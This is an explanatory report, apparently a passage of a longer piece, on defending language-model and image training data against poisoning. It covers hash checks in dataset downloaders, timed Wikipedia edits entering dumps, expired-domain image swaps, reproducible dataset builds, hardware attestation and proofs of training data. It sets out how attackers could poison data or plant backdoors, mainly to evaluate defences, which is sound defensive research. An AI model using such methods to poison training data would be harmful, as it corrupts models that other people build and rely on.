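Another way to keep more images is to use a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) describes a simple one. The software shrinks the picture to 64 pixels, turns it grey, and calculates the average brightness. It then writes one bit for each pixel to record whether it is brighter or darker than the average. A compressed copy of the lighthouse photograph gives the same or nearly the same 64 bits, while its SHA-256 hash is completely different. With perceptual hashes, a downloader could keep many of the images in Conceptual Captions that had only been compressed or resized.

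But a perceptual hash discards most of the detail in a picture, so a vast number of different pictures share the same hash. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies showing that an attacker can adjust a picture until its perceptual hash matches a chosen value. They conclude that switching to perceptual hashes "would not meaningfully prevent" their attack. COYO-700M comes with only perceptual hashes, which can show whether a website has merely resized a picture but aren't reliable against an attacker.

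A better perceptual hash might be harder to fool in this way, but it would still have to accept changes that people can't see, and some poison consists of such changes. The altered images in *Trainwreck* look normal when viewed one at a time, but they make a classifier trained on them less accurate.

As a compromise, a downloader could reject an image only if it had changed noticeably and its domain had also changed owners. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to search for past attacks, though they didn't propose it as a defence. In Conceptual Captions, it flagged only one domain with more than ten images, whereas exact hashes alone would have rejected 1.8 million images. The combination is weaker than an exact hash because it would miss an intruder on somebody else's website and any poison too faint for the image comparison to detect. A stricter version would reject every changed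 image on a domain with a new owner, however small the change. When the researchers tried this with exact hashes, it flagged just two more domains, both false alarms in which the owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it. The combination deserves a test on a larger dataset.

### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets, the face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub, included cryptographic hashes of their images. After the researchers wrote to all the curators, SHA-256 hashes were added to six more: Conceptual Captions 3M and its larger successor, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION-5B had previously included hashes of only its addresses and captions. CommonPool's curators also publish SHA-256 hashes of its images. But MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which were released in 2023 after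 the first version of the paper, came without hashes.

A published hash helps only if someone compares it with the download. PubFig and FaceScrub have no official download program, so Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial ones for each. Only one FaceScrub program checked the hashes automatically. One PubFig program could check them if the user ran a separate script, and the others ignored them.

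The standard program for larger datasets is img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option to it that compares SHA-256 hashes and drops any image that doesn't match. In October 2026, the *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software, still listed this option as off by default. Without it, the program still computes a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads, but only stores the result. If an attacker has replaced the lighthouse, the program records the hash of the attacker's picture and continues.

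To turn on the check, the user must specify the list's hash column and the hash type. The PyPI page describes this as a step for people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Its example, for LAION-5B, uses MD5.

CommonPool is an example of a dataset with good hashes that its users never check. DataComp provides a script that downloads the images with img2dataset, but its instructions don't mention hash checks. The download command leaves the check off, at least in the version quoted in *How to deal with images that cannot be downloaded?*, a GitHub discussion that vtddggg opened in 2023. Turning the check on would protect everyone who uses the script, but they would get fewer images.

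| Dataset | Published hashes of the images | Does the usual download program check them by default? |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Cryptographic | In one of six popular programs |
| PubFig | Cryptographic | No; one of six popular programs offers a separate check |
| Conceptual Captions (both), LAION-400M, LAION-5B | SHA-256, added after the researchers' warning | No; optional in img2dataset |
| CommonPool | SHA-256 | No, judging by the 2023 version of its script |
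| COYO-700M | Perceptual only | No; img2dataset handles only cryptographic hashes |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | None when the researchers checked | There is nothing to check |

General-purpose download programs don't fill the gap. In June 2026, a user of curl, one of the most widely used, suggested on its mailing list adding a way to check a file against a given hash. Someone replied that people had often proposed this but nobody had built it. Users can run a separate hashing program on a download, which is easy for one file but has to be automated for millions.

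Recent projects still download old lists without such a check. *Theia* (2026) used pictures from Incidents1M, a dataset of disasters and accidents that its curators distribute as a list of addresses with labels. Many links were dead, so the download program kept trying further addresses until it had 100,000 intact images. It checked that each file had arrived complete and wasn't an error page saved under an image's name. The paper doesn't describe comparing the files with hashes of the original pictures. An intact picture from a domain's new owner would have passed both tests and counted towards the total.

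## Can a signed snapshot stop edits timed to enter it?

Hash checks don't help against snapshot-timing poisoning, because the curator's own copy already contains the malicious edit. Suppose an encyclopedia article gives the height of a lighthouse as 40 metres. At 11:50 an attacker changes it to 400. The curator copies the page at noon, and at 12:05 a volunteer restores the right number. The curator then hashes and signs the finished snapshot, which still contains the wrong height. The signature is valid, and correcting the snapshot afterwards would break it.

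A curator therefore has to act before signing, either by making it hard to predict when the data will be copied or by giving moderators time to correct the copy.

### Why a few minutes can be enough

Carlini and colleagues found that half of all reversions in the Wikipedia edit records they studied came within about five minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would probably be reverted before the next dump. The attack becomes practical when outsiders can predict roughly when the curator will copy a page. They could do this in 2022 because Wikimedia made its dumps on fixed dates and went through the articles in a regular, documented order.

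Copies of a poisoned dump can also outlast the original. The Wikimedia Foundation deletes its dumps after about six months, according to the notes to *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*. Researchers uploaded those old dump files to a public archive so that others could repeat their work.

Many developers build on these dumps. More than 75 per cent of the training words for BERT, an early language model from Google, came from English Wikipedia, and its multilingual version was trained only on Wikipedia. DBpedia, a public database of facts, extracts its entries from the dumps. Carlini and colleagues imagine a user asking such a database which politicians were gang members. A small, well-timed edit could put an innocent person on the list, possibly for months, because these databases are rarely updated.

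### Estimates for Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues thought it would be unethical to test the attack with real edits, so they used the public record of edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They searched it for the comments that editors typically leave when they undo someone's work, then measured the time since the immediately preceding edit. This understates the delay whenever the edit being undone was an earlier one. They combined these delays with estimates of when Wikimedia had copied each article to calculate how often a timed edit would arrive before the copy and still be there when it was made.

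The researchers estimated that an attacker could get timed edits into the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. The estimate is cautious because they assumed the value least favourable to the attacker wherever a time was uncertain, and allowed only one attempt per article, although a real attacker could try again. About 32 per cent of reversions took more than an hour, so an attacker's timing often need not be precise.

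But Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive IP addresses, and the researchers think such measures would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5 per cent. They also used hindsight to choose the most favourable timing, which they consider a minor problem.

Rate limits and bans mainly obstruct someone who wants to alter a large part of the encyclopedia. An attacker who cares about one article needs very few edits, and the same calculation gives the average chance that a single timed edit gets into the dump. NSA and its partners say attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", which makes a low estimate for one attempt sound like an upper limit. They also omit that the figure applies only to the English edition.

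The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller Wikipedias tended to be more exposed because Wikimedia copied them faster and at a steadier pace, which made the timing more predictable. Some of the lowest figures may reflect the method more than actual safety. In languages with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the researchers could place the moment of copying only within a wide interval, and their cautious assumptions then produced very small estimates. They stress that bans and rate limits make the high figures unlikely in practice too. Still, non-English datasets often depend more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

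All these percentages describe how much malicious text could have entered a dump. The study didn't train a language model on poisoned articles, so it doesn't show how much harm the text would do.

### Copying pages in random order

One defence Carlini and colleagues propose is to copy the articles in random order. The English dump already took nearly a day, so random ordering needn't make it slower. An attacker who doesn't know when a page will be copied has to keep the malicious edit in place all day to be sure the dump includes it.

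Editors typically took five minutes to revert a bad edit, but the average was 2.5 hours because a minority of edits survived for a long time. If the curator copies each page at a random moment within 24 hours, the chance of copying a particular bad edit is 2.5/24, or about 10 per cent. Random timing therefore protects about 90 per cent of the articles.

That leaves roughly 10.5 per cent exposed. The 6.5 per cent estimated with no defence is lower because it is a deliberately low estimate for an attacker with imprecise timing. An attacker who knew the exact minute of copying would succeed almost every time against a fixed order. Random order removes that advantage, but it doesn't stop ordinary vandalism that happens to be live when the curator reaches the page.

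The 89.5 per cent figure also depends on the attacker giving up after one revert. An attacker with many accounts could automatically restore the edit each time, which the researchers accept would weaken the protection. They also note that detection time varies by page. It may be much longer than 2.5 hours for an article that few people watch or in a language with few moderators.

### Holding the snapshot for a day

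The other proposal is to copy the pages, wait, apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, and then publish. In the lighthouse example, the copy made at noon still gives the height as 400 metres, but the volunteer's correction at 12:05 goes into it before the curator signs. Carlini and colleagues calculate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism reverted in time from 50 to 90 per cent, so a fifth as much would remain in the snapshot.

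A hold works better than random order against repeat attackers. Once the curator has copied the page, a second malicious edit comes too late, because only trusted moderators can still change the copy. The curator has to enforce this limit strictly, or attackers could use the waiting period to delete accurate text. But on a site that anyone can edit, the limit can also block good corrections, so if the volunteer who corrected the lighthouse isn't on the trusted list, the snapshot keeps the error.

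The 90 per cent figure covers only edits that somebody reverted, so it leaves out vandalism that nobody noticed. Later data from Wikimedia also suggests that many reverts take longer. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia projects. Editors reverted 55 per cent of them within 48 hours and 62 per cent within a week, but 13 per cent lasted more than a year.

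These numbers are a reason to doubt that a one-day hold would remove 90 per cent of bad edits everywhere. They also suggest that a longer hold would add little, since going from two days to a week catches only another 7 per cent. They don't refute the estimate for English Wikipedia, though, because they cover every kind of revert on every project. The 30 projects with the largest share of late reverts were all editions of Wiktionary, the sister dictionary. In each, at least 96 per cent of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit, which looks more like bulk maintenance than a response to vandals.

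Neither defence helps if a moderator reads the malicious edit and accepts it. A false height of 400 metres for a lighthouse is easy to notice, but a false height of 41 metres might go uncorrected for years. NSA and its partners give the example of hidden watermarks, which look normal to a reviewer but affect what a model learns. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could introduce imperceptible changes gradually. Edits that moderators accept don't need precise timing, because they stay in the live article and enter every later dump.

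### Wikimedia's dumps in 2026

Carlini and colleagues described the attack and the defences to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners recommended both random order and a holding period, naming Wikipedia as an example of a site that should use them. Wikimedia has changed its dumps a good deal since then, but in its public records of the work it gives other reasons for the changes.

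Wikimedia has made dumps only on the 1st of each month since the mid-month run ended, according to a reply to the complaint *SQL metadata files problem*. A monthly schedule gives attackers fewer dumps to target, but each poisoned dump remains the newest for longer.

The Wikimedia Foundation decided in January 2026 to publish a new set of files, called MediaWiki Content File Exports, and to mark the old full-history and current-page dumps as deprecated. It did not plan to remove the older file of articles and templates, which has no direct equivalent in the new system. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, lists the goals as guaranteeing levels of service and switching off the old export. Neither that entry nor the record of the January decision mentions poisoning, random order or a holding period, so Wikimedia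 has probably not adopted either recommendation.

The new system also works differently from the one that Carlini and colleagues measured. Each day, Wikimedia updates an internal table of the current revision of every page on every wiki, which it uses as an intermediate step in producing the exports, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The old percentages therefore don't describe the new exports, for which there seems to be no public estimate.

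A revert can protect the export only if it reaches Wikimedia's internal data before the export is made. In 2025, an engineer on Wikimedia Phabricator checked a related table that holds every revision and found that 99.6 per cent of changes had arrived within 24 hours. If one of the missing changes were a revert, an export made at that moment would contain the bad version.

Each new export comes with a list of SHA-256 digests, which replaces the older MD5 and SHA-1 checksums. The software writes this list automatically after exporting a wiki, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The digests would match a file in which the lighthouse article gives the height as 400 metres.

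Holding a monthly dump for one day, with advance notice, would disrupt users much less than losing half the dumps, as they did when the mid-month dump disappeared without notice in January. A user complained that the disappearance had broken people's workflows, and an engineer agreed that Wikimedia should have announced it first. Deciding which moderators' corrections to accept across hundreds of wikis would be harder than delaying the dump.

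### What revision records let a user check

Users can do some of this checking themselves, because Wikipedia keeps unusually good provenance, recording every edit as a revision with its own number and timestamp. For the lighthouse article, the record would show that the revision giving 400 metres was ten minutes old when the curator copied it, and that a volunteer reverted it five minutes later. Age is useful evidence even without a revert, since sceptical readers have had many more chances to see a month-old sentence than a ten-minute-old one.

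The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* include a public history of edits that marks which revisions editors later reverted. Wikimedia's software finds most of these reverts by comparing hashes. A matching SHA-1 digest means the page's text has returned to an earlier version, so the software marks the revisions in between as reverted. This method misses corrections that don't restore the earlier text exactly. If the volunteer restores the height and also fixes a comma, the page has a new digest and the software doesn't mark the bad revision.

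The public history appears once a month, around the end of the first week. Someone who downloads a dump made on the 1st may have to wait until the following month to learn which of its newest edits survived. In 2026, Wikimedia's engineers worked on calculating the "reverted" marks daily. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike* records that an early version missed the most basic pattern, in which a page goes from one text to another and back again. The tests missed the error because they left out the text in the middle. The engineers rewrote the method, but a "reverted" mark is still the output of a program and can be wrong.

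A more convenient source is Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service for organisations that use its content in bulk. Its *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists what can accompany an article: the revision's number and timestamps, the previous revision's number, the editor's history, whether the revision is flagged as stable, and a machine-learning estimate of the probability that someone will revert it. In *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, the company tells customers they can take the latest edit or wait for the next one, depending on how much risk they accept. This is the closest existing practice to the proposed holding period, but each customer must decide how long to wait.

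The estimated probability is only a rough guide. In one example that Wikimedia Enterprise published, an editor with more than 1,600 edits tried to simplify a table cell in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model estimated a 72 per cent chance that the edit would be reverted. A developer who discarded every edit with such a high score would lose some good text and might still keep a subtle malicious edit that scored low. The company also cautions that a single revision can't establish much trust, even from the most trusted editor, and that trust grows only over several revisions. Its help page *What are Credibility Signals* says the signals are not filters or judgements about which edits are good.

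A signature can make revision records more dependable, but it doesn't show whether an edit was malicious. Wikimedia's stored edit history is "not entirely immutable", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document edit history shift*, and moderators can hide a revision's text or its editor's name. The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations keep data provenance records in a signed, append-only database. If a curator signs the list of revision numbers in a snapshot, a developer who later learns that editors reverted a revision can check whether the training data contained it.

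### Common Crawl's exposure

Random order and a holding period would do little for most pages in Common Crawl, which have no moderators and are unlikely to be corrected in time. A page's owner can leave malicious text up for months and doesn't need to predict when the crawler will visit. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could also buy an expired domain that appeared in an earlier archive and wait for the crawler to return, which would add the new content to later archives. They didn't test this.

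Common Crawl revisits old addresses, but unevenly. More than 90 per cent of its visits to the domains the researchers had bought went to a single domain, and some of the others received relatively few visits over three years. The researchers' servers answered with "not found", which may have made the crawler return less often. These observations are too limited to support an estimate like the 6.5 per cent for Wikipedia. The archives may also contain pages from moderated forums and wikis. A timed post there could survive in the archived copy after moderators remove it from the site, but the study gives no figure for those pages either.

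The size of the crawl gives less protection than it seems to, because developers train on filtered selections of it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that one megabyte of added text would make up about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl archive. If the same text passed the filters for CC-100, a multilingual dataset built from the crawl, it would make up about 12 millionths of the English part and 9.1 per cent of the part for Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

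## What would a reproducible dataset build prove?

Users of a filtered dataset such as CC-100 can download the Common Crawl archives it came from, but they mostly take the curator's word for how it was built from them. An intruder on the curator's machines could add a thousand pages during filtering, and the curator might sign the result without noticing. If the build is reproducible, an outsider can repeat it and find the extra pages.

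### Rebuilding software

The idea comes from the Reproducible Builds project, a group of free software developers. The project's *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies" of the output.

Anyone can read the source code of an open-source program, but most people install a version that somebody else has compiled, and they can't tell whether it matches the source. An attacker who controls the compiling machine can therefore add malicious code that the program's developers never see. Reproducible Builds proposes that several parties compile the same source, agree on the correct result and treat any different result as suspect. To escape notice, the attacker would have to corrupt the other builders too, or change the source, where people can read the change.

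Making builds reproducible across a whole operating system took years. Developers first tried a mass rebuild of packages from Debian, a version of Linux, in September 2013, and could reproduce 24 per cent of those they rebuilt, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). The figure is now about 96 per cent under controlled conditions. In May 2026 Debian's release team began blocking new packages that it couldn't reproduce, though it still allows exceptions.

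In a message to a Debian mailing list about the new rule, Gevers (2026) separates two kinds of test. One builds a package under deliberately varied conditions to see whether the output changes. The other tries to recreate the exact files that Debian distributes, which is what matters to the people who install them. Debian's service for the second test uses rebuilderd, a program that monitors official package collections and tries to reproduce them (Reproducible Builds, 2026). There seems to be no such service for training datasets.

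### Fixed inputs

To make a dataset reproducible, a curator has to keep the input files, code and settings unchanged. Anyone who reruns the build should then get an output with the same hash.

A reproducible build can't use the live web as its input. Reproducible Builds' *Volatile inputs can disappear* warns against relying on remote data at all, and advises builders who must use it to keep checksums and backups. Images on the web quickly change or disappear, as the altered files in Conceptual Captions and the dead links in CommonPool showed. Two honest curators who crawled the same addresses a year apart would get different datasets, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether anyone had tampered with the data.

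An archived crawl is a much better input. In *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), Common Crawl's executive director says the organisation can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl cuts off long pages, at one mebibyte (about a million bytes) before March 2025 and at five since then, but everyone who rebuilds the dataset starts from the same shortened text.

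A reproducible build helps text datasets more than image datasets. An outsider can repeat LAION-400M's search of Common Crawl for image addresses, but not the CLIP scoring that decided which images to keep, because nobody saved the original images.

### Two builds from one archive

Suppose an archive contains four pages: an article about a lighthouse, a near copy of it, a casino advertisement, and a page where an attacker has written a false history of the lighthouse. The curator publishes a script that removes advertisements and near copies. While the script runs, an intruder on the curator's server adds a page that isn't in the archive to the output. The curator signs the result, and an outsider then runs the same script on the same archive.

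| Page | In the archive? | Curator's output | Outsider's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse article | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Near copy of the article | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| Casino advertisement | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| Attacker's false history | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Intruder's page | No | Present | Absent |

The two outputs have different hashes. If the curator has also published a digest for each page, the outsider can compare the lists, find the one extra digest and confirm that no page in the archive produces it. But the false history is in both outputs, and ten more rebuilders would keep it too, so their agreement would not be evidence that it was harmless.

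The intruder could instead change the script so that it adds the fifth page whenever anyone runs it. Both outputs would then match, but the malicious instruction would be in published code, which people can read, unlike billions of web pages. If a reviewer has checked the code and the rebuild succeeds, they can conclude that the dataset contains only what that code selected from that archive. This also limits a dishonest curator, who can still pick a poisoned archive or write a filter that favours poisoned pages, but can't secretly add pages and claim that the filter chose them.

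### What makes two honest builds differ

Large pipelines split their work among many machines, and the order in which those machines finish can change the output. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem in training, where the documents a run reads depend on the order of the data files and the number of parallel workers. In a filtering pipeline, two builds may select the same pages but write them in a different order, which changes the hash of the finished file. The curator can avoid this by sorting the pages, for instance by their digests, before hashing the collection.

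Removing near copies is harder to repeat, because the usual methods involve random choices. *Manacá-1B* (2026) uses one of these methods, MinHash, on the training text of a Brazilian-Portuguese language model. In a typical version, the software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, applies a set of randomly chosen hash functions to every run, and keeps the smallest value from each function. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value for any one function equals their overlap *J*, which is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two documents combined.

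Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the software groups the values into bands and looks only for documents that share every value in at least one band. With 20 bands of five values each, it finds a pair with probability 1 − (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰. That is more than 99.9 per cent for an overlap of 0.8, but only 47 per cent for an overlap of 0.5. If two builders choose their hash functions separately and delete every match, they will disagree on about half the pairs with an overlap of 0.5. Publishing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its hash functions, removes this difference.

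The order in which software reads documents can also change which ones it removes as copies. Suppose article A resembles B, and B resembles C, but A and C are too different to count as copies. Software that reads A first may keep A, delete B and then keep C. If it reads B first, it may keep only B. The curator therefore has to fix the order of the documents before removing copies, since sorting the output afterwards won't restore C.

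Filters that use a machine-learning model can give slightly different results on the same text, because graphics processors (GPUs) may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. For this reason, *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) fixes its dataset with a SHA-256 hash but doesn't claim that its training runs can be repeated bit for bit. A quality classifier only has to compute scores, which is easier to repeat than training, but a page that scores 0.500001 in one build and 0.499999 in the next would pass a threshold of 0.5 only in the first. If this happened to one in a million of the 9.7 billion documents left after duplicates were removed from Olmo 3's data, two untampered builds would differ by 9,700 documents.

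An inserted page would still stand out among those differences, because it has no counterpart in the archive. A poisoned page would be harder to notice if it was in the archive and an intruder had pushed it past the classifier. Publishing every page's score would help, since a rebuilder could then check whether each disputed page was close to the threshold. The curator could also make the hashes match by supplying the scores as a fixed input, but rebuilders would then be trusting the scores without checking them.

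Deletion requests conflict with reproducibility more directly. When a publisher asks for pages to be removed, Common Crawl leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, according to Skrenta, but the old archive files stay as they are. According to Search Engine Journal, The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that material from The New York Times and Danish publishers was still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove it. In June 2026, American news publishers told Common Crawl to stop collecting their content and delete its archive (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

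If a court or a settlement forced Common Crawl to delete pages from its old files, nobody could fully rebuild the datasets that included those pages. If the curator had hashed the dataset into a Merkle tree, it could keep a deleted page's digest without its text. Outsiders could then still check every other page against the original root, but they would have to trust the curator about what the deleted page contained.

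### What open datasets publish

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained language models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, comes close to providing what a rebuilder needs. Its developers recorded the SHA-256 hash of each of the 298,102 documents they had crawled and checked the copy used for all later work against that list. Each cleaning step produced a report with its settings, its inputs and the hash of the script that ran. If a rebuild didn't match the original, an outsider could use these reports to find the step where the two first differed.

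Web datasets are thousands of times larger, and their documentation tends to be less exact. The Olmo 3 report describes its filters in order and gives the number of documents left after each, rounded to the nearest hundred million. Someone who rebuilt the dataset and got 11 billion documents instead of 9.7 billion would know something was different, but a thousand inserted pages would change the count by about one part in ten million, too little to show in the rounded figure.

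FineWeb, a large English dataset, also comes from Common Crawl. Its makers processed the text with a program called datatrove. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes datatrove's design as particularly suitable for reproducible construction, but somebody would still have to run the program again and compare the result with the published dataset to show that FineWeb itself can be reproduced.

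*Manacá-1B* deliberately trades size for better provenance and reproducibility. It uses about 20 billion tokens of openly licensed text and takes most of its general text from GigaVerbo, an existing web dataset. A rebuild starting from GigaVerbo would check the cleaning done for *Manacá-1B*, but it would miss anything an intruder had inserted while GigaVerbo's curators were filtering the web.

Some developers publish a hash of the script that generates a dataset instead of a hash of the dataset itself. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tests systems that search a collection of documents before answering. The full files for its collections of up to 200,000 documents are no longer available. The paper gives the generating script's SHA-256 hash, along with the random seed and the source data, and reports that two runs produce identical collections apart from the order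 on disk. Outsiders can therefore all build the same collection, but they can't confirm that it is the one the researchers used, which is the test that Gevers says matters for Debian's users.

Nobody appears to have reported an independent rebuild of FineWeb or Olmo 3's data that matched the published version bit for bit. Until someone does, it is hard to know how many unexplained differences an honest rebuild would produce, or whether anyone would notice a small insertion among them.

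### Checking a sample

An outsider who can't do a full rebuild can check a random sample instead. The curator would first sign the dataset and record which archive file and position each document came from. The outsider would then pick documents at random, extract their text from the archive again and compare its digests with those of the signed copies.

If an intruder has inserted 1,000 pages, a random sample of 0.1 per cent of the dataset will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A sample of 1 per cent will almost certainly include one. For a dataset of 9.7 billion documents, these samples would contain 9.7 million and 97 million documents. Checking them would be a lot of work, but far less than processing the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started with. Sampling doesn't show whether the curator wrongly removed a page or kept two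 near copies, because those decisions depend on documents outside the sample.

### Atlas: trusting hardware instead of a second builder

Another approach is to run the pipeline once, on hardware that can produce evidence of what it ran. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel's research laboratories, describes such a system. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that shields a program's memory from other software on the machine, including software run by the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a report of which software it loaded.

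Suppose a developer pays a cloud company to filter a dataset. Atlas's software on the company's machines first hashes the incoming files and compares the hashes with known good values that the files' producer has registered. The filter then runs inside the trusted execution environment. Afterward, Atlas records the input and output hashes, the software and the operations performed, and signs the record with a key generated by the protected hardware. The record also includes the hash of the earlier record for each input, so a chain of records leads from a finished model back to its original data.

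Atlas stores these records in a transparency log based on Sigstore's Rekor. Anyone checking a model verifies the signatures and file hashes, then the hardware's reports, and finally the chain, as far back as they choose. If an employee of the cloud company later added a page to the filter's output, the file would no longer match its signed record.

Spoczynski and colleagues assume that cloud companies, websites that distribute models and datasets, and even the producers of those files may be malicious and work together. They trust the operators of the log, the people who verify the records and the users of the model. They also assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as a program's timing. This threat model covers poisoning by someone inside the pipeline. But if a page was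 already poisoned when the producer registered the dataset, it is part of the "known good" value, and Atlas would protect it with the rest of the data.

The prototype is evidence that the design works with existing tools, but it gives little indication of the overhead for web data. The researchers tested it while fine-tuning (further training) two existing models, BERT and BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They report that Atlas made training less than 8 per cent slower, mainly because generating records takes time, and that storing earlier results and checking files in parallel cut verification time by up to half. They call these results preliminary. Neither case study involved filtering a web crawl, and the researchers based their security analysis on the design without staging attacks.

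GPU support is another gap. Atlas protects data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, but the Atlas paper says that hardware attestation for GPUs is still difficult. A classifier running on a GPU could therefore be the least protected step in a filtering pipeline.

### Proving which data trained a model

A developer could publish a reproducible dataset and then train on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for ways to catch this. In their scheme, the developer gives a verifier the dataset, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Retraining the model to check the developer's claim would take as much computation as the original training, and small hardware differences would still produce slightly different weights (the numbers that make up the model),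 so the paper proposes tests that need less computation.

The first test ties the order of training to the data. The developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. Changing one word of one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order. This makes it very hard to train a model first and then invent a different dataset that would explain its checkpoints.

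The second test relies on a model briefly fitting examples it has just trained on better than text it hasn't seen. If the lighthouse article was in the seventh segment of the training data, the model's error on it should drop noticeably between the sixth and seventh checkpoints. The verifier measures this drop for a small sample from each segment. If the results for a segment look wrong, the verifier repeats the training on that segment and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the reported ones.

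Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights), trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on models from the Pythia family with up to one billion parameters. The first two tests, using a sample of 1 per cent of the data, took about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training. The researchers detected records spliced from two training runs, checkpoints that no training had produced, and segments from which they had left out as little as 5 per cent of the claimed data.

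Secret additions are much harder to find, because the verifier can't test the model on examples it doesn't know about. In one experiment, the sampling test missed a 5 per cent addition of undisclosed computer code to a single segment, although the weights changed by a suspicious amount and retraining the segment confirmed the difference. The added code came to about 25 million tokens, or 0.28 per cent of the whole run, whereas some poisoning attacks that Carlini and colleagues cite need only 0.001 per cent of the data. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

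The verifier also has to see the training data and the model, which many companies would refuse to share. But a verifier who has the data can search it for poison, which may be more useful than confirming that the developer listed it correctly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its private data. In principle, the developer could publish the Merkle root of a secret dataset, then prove that training on that dataset produced a given model. Unlike the tests Choi and colleagues propose, such a proof gives a mathematical guarantee, but generating it takes far longer than the training itself.

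*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of several systems. One of them, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove each full training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters in the version tested. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues checked took 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps one after another would take half a year, even for a network a twelfth of GPT-2's size.

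*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces the computation needed by proving only a limited kind of fine-tuning, LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers one example, its source, its licence and a digest of the code that prepared it. Each training step has a proof that its examples came from the committed dataset and that the update to the matrices followed the declared rules, within a small allowance for rounding. The system combines these into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to verify.

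Generating the proof took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of the matrices. The larger mixture has 200,000 examples, so one pass through it in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps. A single machine would therefore need about 15 to 27 hours to prove the run, which is practical for a model that a company updates occasionally.

The developer can also prove that training stayed within set limits, such as a maximum number of medical examples in each pass. But the proof relies on the labels in the committed dataset. If a poisoned example has a false source or an innocent category, the proof will still confirm that the developer used it within the limits. The proof also covers the unchanged original model only by its hash, so any poison from its earlier training remains. If the developer keeps the dataset secret, outsiders who might have recognised a poisoned example never see it.

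Liang and colleagues handle much larger models, but they don't prove anything about the training data. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The researchers add up measurements of the main operations to estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They state that the proof covers only this evaluation and doesn't guarantee the model's provenance or safety.

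An auditor who had already found a poisoned page could use this method to measure how well a secret model predicts the page's text. An unusually good prediction would hint that the model had trained on the page, but Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was in the training data.

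## What if the content was malicious at its source?

Hashes, revision records and rebuilds all compare data with another version of it. If a page was malicious when the crawler first reached it, there is no earlier, clean version to compare it with.

NSA and its partners acknowledge this limit in their advice on web crawls. They write that crawled datasets have no trusted curators to catch malicious edits and no "original curated views" to attach a hash to.

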